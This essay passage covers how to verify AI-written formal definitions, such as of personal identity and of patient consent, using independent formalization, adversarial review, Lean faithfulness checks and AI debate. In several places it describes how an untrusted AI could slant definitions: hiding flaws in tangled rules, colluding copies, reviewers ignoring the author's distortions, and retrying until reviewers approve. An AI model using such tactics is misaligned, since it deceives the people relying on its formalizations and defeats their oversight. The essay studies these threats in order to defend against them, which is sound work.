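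Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But on some inputs as many as eight failed together. Even if every program had failed independently on 1% of the inputs, the chance of eight failing together at least once in a million tests would have been roughly 1 in 5,000. Ganssle quotes Knight and Leveson's conclusion that the results reject a model based on independence at the 99% confidence level. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

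Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working alone tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, such as boundary cases. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. Philosophers may also overlook the same unusual cases. If none of the three philosophers had thought of a second copy of Anna, comparing their definitions with the AI's might not have exposed what the AI's definition left out.

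Language models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. This may be partly because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which would affect people too. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

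*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. These studies cover older models and don't involve formalization, but the link between accuracy and shared errors gives little reason to expect newer models' errors to be more independent.

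A test of 15 models on Colombian law shows how to use several models despite this. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The last figure is more encouraging for someone hoping to catch a distortion, because a single formalization that differs from the rest can alert her to a problem the majority missed. She still has to work out whether that formalization is right.

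The remaining 1.6% gives a rough idea of how large $c$ might be in that test. If each model had been right only half the time and their errors had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong on about 0.003% of the questions. Some of the 1.6% may come from faulty questions. Nobody has measured $c$ for philosophical definitions.

An untrusted AI could also cause shared errors in a way that these studies didn't measure. Copies of it could choose the same slanted definition without communicating, because they have the same aims and reason in the same way, so people should count all copies of one model as a single formalizer. They should also be careful about letting an AI judge the comparison, since Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model used as a judge tends to accept wrong answers that it would also have given.

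### Disagreement between honest parties

The first main objection is that honest philosophers also disagree, so disagreement doesn't show that anyone has distorted the question. If the AI had adopted the third philosopher's definition because it wanted people to use the machine, the table would have looked ordinary, and independent formalization wouldn't have revealed the motive.

But independent formalization can make the AI's motive matter less. From the AI's file alone, people might have concluded that Anna is on Mars. With all four files, they can see that the answer depends on whether she needs the same brain, even if the AI argues for one side.

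Some engineers also treat disagreement as a reason to stop, without first asking which side is at fault. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system with two independently written programs that turned the signals red whenever their results differed. A government deciding whether to approve the machine could similarly refuse to rely on a theorem about personal identity while reasonable formalizations gave different answers. But if reasonable formalizations almost always disagree, this rule would almost always prevent the government from relying on the theorems, and people would either learn nothing from them or start ignoring the rule. An AI could also submit a defensible definition just to create a disagreement and block a decision.

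Independent formalization is most useful when people with opposing views reach the same result. If philosophers who disagree about free will all found that a proposed law would punish people for things they couldn't have prevented, it would be hard to attribute their agreement to a slanted definition. Their agreement would be weaker evidence if they had all used the same framework, such as possible worlds, because a distortion in the framework would affect every formalization.

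### An AI that wrote the question

The second objection is that the AI may have influenced the informal question before anyone formalized it. Suppose it asks, "Does Anna survive her trip to Mars?" The word "trip" suggests that somebody travels from one place to the other, and "her" suggests that it is Anna. Three honest philosophers might all assume that the woman who steps out is the one who stepped in, and argue only about her condition. Their agreement would reflect the AI's wording, and $c$ in the formula would be close to 1.

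Knight and Leveson criticize an earlier software experiment for a similar reason. The experiment used three specifications in three languages, but one person wrote all of them, so the "independence was syntactic only".

To prevent this, the first step of the procedure has people write the question before they consult an AI. That may be difficult, because people often discover what they want to ask by talking it over, increasingly with AI systems. They could ask several people to word the question separately and give each version to different formalizers. If the answer changes with the wording, they should examine the wording before the definitions.

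People can also start from what they need the concept for. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, recommends working through at least three uses of a concept, one at a time, before looking for a definition that fits them all. He picks uses that are as different as possible, and compares the method to triangulating a point on a map. For personal identity, people could ask who owns Anna's house after the machine has run, who should go to prison for a crime she committed last year, and whether she should dread an operation that the woman on Mars will have tomorrow.

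Three practical questions would be harder for an AI to slant than one abstract sentence, especially if different people chose the questions. For example, a definition that can't describe two copies would fail if both claimed the house. Wentworth's advice comes from experience with research on AI, and nobody seems to have tested it against an adversary. The three uses might also require three different definitions, which would show that "Is she Anna?" is several questions.

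## What adversarial review can and cannot catch

A critic can refute a definition with one case where it clearly fails, while defending it requires showing that it works in every case. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose a woman glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. She believes, correctly and with good reason, that it is noon, but most philosophers would say she doesn't know it. Cases like this persuaded most of them to give up the definition, and they still haven't agreed on a replacement.

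Adversarial review tries to use this advantage by having a person or an AI look for places where a formal statement doesn't match the informal question. The reviewer doesn't have to write a second version, as independent formalization requires. Critics can also find mistakes that ordinary readers miss. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that translates research papers into Lean. While working on a peer-reviewed paper, the system found a counterexample to one of the paper's lemmas, so the published proof doesn't work as written, though the theorem may still be true.

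### Attacking a definition of consent

Suppose a hospital wants to give its patients' medical records to a company, and people ask an AI whether this would wrong the patients. The AI returns a Lean file with these contents:

- **Definition:** a patient consents to a use of her records if her file contains no objection to it.
- **First axiom:** using a patient's records with her consent doesn't wrong her.
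- **Second axiom:** every patient is free to send the hospital an objection.
- **Theorem:** if no file contains an objection, giving the records to the company wrongs no patient.

The proof is valid and both axioms sound reasonable. A reviewer could start with test cases that the definition must classify correctly, and write down her own answers before applying it.

| Patient | By the definition | Reviewer's answer |
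|---|---|---|
| She signed a form agreeing to the plan | Consents | Consents |
| She refused in a letter, which is in her file | Doesn't consent | Doesn't consent |
| She has been in a coma since she arrived | Consents | Doesn't consent |
| Nobody told her about the plan | Consents | Doesn't consent |
| She refused by phone, but the clerk forgot to note it | Consents | Doesn't consent |

The definition passes the first two tests but fails the other three. An AI that chose its own tests could run only the first two. The definition also implies that the hospital could obtain everyone's consent by shredding the letters.

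The reviewer can also attack the file with a prover, by asking it to prove the opposite of the theorem or to show that nothing can meet the theorem's conditions. Neither attack works here, because a hospital with one patient and an empty file meets all the conditions. But the reviewer can add her own judgment that sharing a patient's records after the patient has refused by phone wrongs the patient. The prover can then derive a contradiction in the case of the forgotten phone call. The patient consents according to the definition, so the first axiom implies that sharing her records doesn't wrong her, but the added judgment implies that it does. Anyone who accepts the judgment has to reject the definition or the axiom.

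Next, the reviewer removes the axioms one at a time. The proof still works without the second axiom, so the patients' freedom to object plays no part in the argument and only makes it look better. The proof fails without the first axiom. She can then replace the word "consent" in that axiom with its definition, which gives "using a patient's records doesn't wrong her if her file contains no objection," a claim far fewer readers would accept.

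A reviewer can also expose the definition by having someone who hasn't seen the original question translate the formalization back into ordinary language. A translator who sees a term named "consents" may simply write "consents", so the reviewer should first remove the comments and replace the name with a meaningless label. The translation will then be about objections in files and won't mention consent.

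Finally, people can reward a second AI for every mismatch it finds. It is useful to have that AI try to prove something that should be impossible to prove. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes a Lean proof in geometry that relies on results from earlier papers. The researchers had a GPT-6 Astra agent spend several hours trying to prove a stronger result than they believed possible, or to find a counterexample to one of the earlier results. If it had done either, there would probably have been a mistake in the formalization or its sources. They report that one earlier result was wrong in the original paper and that another didn't match its Lean version. A second AI could look for the most shocking theorem that follows from the consent file, such as that a patient in a coma consents to everything.

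### How well reviewers do in practice

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues' system includes a reviewer called the Faithfulness Judge. A tool first removes the comments from the Lean code, because the AI that wrote them could use them to mislead the judge. Four checks follow, using more than one model. Two use back-translation, and in the other two an AI compares the code directly with the original. A final agent decides whether each reported mismatch is real, and one real mismatch is enough to reject the formalization.

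The system also tests new definitions by trying to prove well-known facts about them. If it can't prove a fact, the definition may be wrong. For consent, one such fact might be that a person who has refused has not consented. This can't be proved from the hospital's definition. People also checked the main statements of all seven papers the system formalized, rather than relying on the judge alone.

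*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of AI provers on computer science problems, uses votes instead. Three copies of GPT-5.5 and three of Opus 4.8 compare each problem with a back-translation of its Lean statement, and the same number look for ways to satisfy the statement trivially. At least two copies of each model must approve at both stages. If they reject a statement, the AI that wrote it can revise it, for up to five rounds. This is sensible if the AI is honest, but it also gives a dishonest AI up to five chances to get a distorted statement approved. If the reviewers wrongly approve a distorted statement 10% of the time, and their mistakes in different rounds are independent, the chance that they approve one within five rounds is $1-0.9^5$, or about 41%.

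Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, measured how often reviewers miss errors in 471 Lean statements about mathematical functions, of which 289 were wrong, some deliberately. They compared single AI judges with a combination of an AI judge, a back-translation, a numerical test and a check for vacuous statements.

| Reviewer | Wrong statements accepted (of 289) | Correct statements rejected (of 182) |
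|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 alone | 72 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 28 | 32 |
| All checks combined | 5 | 82 |

The combined checks missed far fewer errors but rejected almost half of the correct statements, so people would have to review many false alarms. Newer models would probably miss fewer errors than these two. But philosophy has no equivalent of the numerical test, which tries particular numbers and caught errors that every AI judge missed. Test cases like the patient in a coma are the closest substitute, and they work only when people agree on the answers.

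One wrong statement was about a list of points in a plane. The source orders them by distance from a central point, but the Lean version required them to be ordered from left to right. The region has no leftmost point, so no such list exists and the statement was vacuous. All the AI judges accepted it. The vacuity check caught it by replacing the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. The proof still worked, which showed that it didn't depend on the conclusion. The comparison is a little unfair to the judges, because Mei and Douglas designed the check after finding this very mistake. The same check would expose the theorem that every free contract is fair, if the proof relied on there being no free contracts. It wouldn't expose the consent theorem, because that proof uses its conclusion.

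Vacuous statements can be much cruder than this. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a collection of algebra problems, lists recurring errors that AI translators make, including defining the central concept as "true". If an AI defined consent this way, everyone would count as consenting to everything. Anyone who read the definition would notice the error, but a reader who looked only at the theorem would miss it.

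People caught some errors that had passed a series of automatic checks. *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (Miller, 2026) describes the kinetic-theory project, in which a mathematician directed an AI that wrote the Lean code. The code had to define a solution of an equation for the motion of many particles. A solution must pass a test with every smooth function that is zero outside some bounded region. The code used a symbol that had once meant "smooth" in Lean's library but now meant a stricter condition. The only function that meets this condition and is zero outside a bounded region is zero everywhere, and anything passes the test with that function. Everything therefore counted as a solution, and the list of axioms still looked normal. Miller noticed the problem by reading the definition, confirmed it in about thirty seconds and corrected it in twelve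 places. A single test case that the definition should reject would also have exposed it.

In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project on the theory of machine learning, the AI missed three false statements in several rounds of its own review. It couldn't prove them and kept proposing bigger changes to the proofs until a person constructed counterexamples. *AI4SLT* recommends rechecking a statement when an AI repeatedly fails to prove it. That check wouldn't expose a slanted definition that the AI had chosen because it made the theorem easy to prove.

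These cases don't show that people are better reviewers overall, since errors that everyone missed go unreported. In a reply to Rute's *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), Timothy Chow thinks an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches the one in a paper, even with a cooperative author. People also have limited time. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

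Public registries can reduce the work of review. *Palomar*, Terence Tao's announcement on What's new, introduces a registry of Lean proofs meant to help readers who aren't experts in Lean. The submission template on Lean's package site puts the statements in a short, separate file so people can read them without the proofs. Authors must also record how they used automation and what review the statements have had. Lean Pool, a collection of finished Lean projects, compares itself with both Palomar and Tau Ceti, and the comparison suggests that Tau Ceti is a single connected library for AI-written mathematics. Many theorems in such a library can depend on one definition, so it makes sense to treat each new AI-written definition as untrusted until it has passed tests like those for consent.

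Registries could also test their reviewers by planting errors. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, did this with a system in which AI agents write verified software. A person reviews each specification for its intent, other agents look for counterexamples, and the system then prevents the coding agents from changing the specification. The proof checkers stopped every planted attack, but the tools that protect the process failed in six places, which Philipp then fixed. Philipp acknowledges that the system can still lock in a wrong specification.

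Someone could test reviewers by mixing slanted definitions of consent with honest ones and counting how many of the slanted ones they find. That would measure the reviewers' skill, but not necessarily their loyalty. A reviewing AI with the same aims as the author might report the planted distortions and ignore the author's, if it could tell which were planted. Even a loyal reviewer may miss the same errors as the author, because different models often share blind spots.

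### When the author argues back

Suppose the reviewer brings up the patient in a coma, and the AI replies that hospitals already treat unconscious patients on the assumption that they would agree. If the reviewer answers that emergency treatment benefits the patient but selling her records doesn't, someone has to judge the argument.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems for contests like this. Two AIs take opposite sides of a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The authors hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Each AI can attack the weakest step in the other's argument, so the debate narrows to a point that the judge can check herself. If both AIs play perfectly, debate could in theory settle the same large class of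 problems as the interactive proofs proposed for a boxed AI.

The early results were encouraging. In a small experiment in the 2018 paper, a program had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. When two competing AIs chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models debate questions about stories that the judges hadn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. In both experiments the questions had known answers, and the AIs could point to evidence in the picture or the story. They may have no comparable evidence in a debate about what consent means.

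Debate also has trouble with arguments that are too tangled to refute, a problem Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. Suppose an AI gives an argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither side knows which. The honest AI can say there must be a mistake somewhere, but if it challenges one step at random, it has only a 1% chance of finding it. A dishonest AI could make the same complaint about a correct argument, so the judge can't tell the two situations apart.

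Lean solves this problem for the proof, however long it is. But an AI can create the same problem in the definitions. Suppose a patient objects by signing a form, a form is valid for 14 days, and clerks take 21 days to check a form and add it to the file. Each rule sounds like ordinary office procedure, but together they mean that no file ever contains a valid objection, so everybody counts as consenting. A reviewer could discover this by asking a prover for an example of a patient who doesn't consent. The problem would be harder to find if the rules let a few objections through and the Lean file contained 300 definitions. The reviewer might then be sure the conclusion was wrong but unable to say which definitions caused the error.

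Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) offer a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. They prove that an honest AI can win with about as much computing power as its opponent, as long as, roughly, small errors in the estimates don't change the answer. Some philosophical arguments won't meet this condition. In the population example, changing the critical level from 0.9 to 1 reversed which population was better. The result also assumes that the question has a correct answer.

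If the AI is the better debater, a human reviewer who argues with it in front of a general audience could lose even when she is right, because the audience judging the debate can be swayed by skill as well as by evidence.

People can reduce this risk by giving the AI less opportunity to argue. The judges could decide about the patient in a coma before they see the definition or hear from either side, using a description that the AI didn't write. Carlsmith's worry about presentation applies to that description too, whoever writes it. Once the judges have decided, the AI could respond only by changing its definition or accepting that the definition conflicts with their answer. This would also exclude good arguments, which sometimes ought to change people's minds, so the judges might hear arguments afterwards and record which of their answers changed.

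### Who decides when there is no agreed answer

Suppose the AI accepts the criticism and changes its definition so that a patient consents if the hospital told her about the plan, she could easily have objected, and she didn't. The new definition gives the right answer in all five test cases. The reviewer then describes a woman who received the notice in a long email that she never opened. Reasonable people disagree about whether her silence counts as consent. Similarly, some countries treat silence as consent to organ donation, while others require donors to sign up.

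A counterexample defeats a definition only if people agree that it is a counterexample. If the author decides, it can accept every awkward consequence and keep its definition, but if the reviewer decides, she can block any theorem by thinking of stranger cases. A panel of philosophers might be fairer, but it would probably disagree too. Fountoulakis and colleagues note that software is easier to test against its purpose when an authoritative document settles what people intended. A privacy law could provide such a document for consent, but the hospital asked whether its plan would wrong the patients, which even a legal plan can do.

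The review can be useful even if nobody wins this argument. The reviewer can turn the disagreement into an explicit condition of the theorem: if ignoring an email counts as consent, then the plan wrongs nobody who ignored it. The people affected or their representatives, rather than either AI, can then decide whether the condition holds. Judges who don't know which answer helps which side could sort the cases. If nearly all of them agree that a patient in a coma doesn't consent, the definition of consent has failed. If they split over the unread email, the reviewer adds it to the theorem as a condition.

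A theorem with ten disputed conditions is hard to use, and people who repeat it will leave most of them out. Listing the conditions also can't help with a case that nobody has thought of. But sometimes people can choose an action that avoids the dispute. The hospital, for example, could share only the records of patients who signed the form, since they consent under both definitions.
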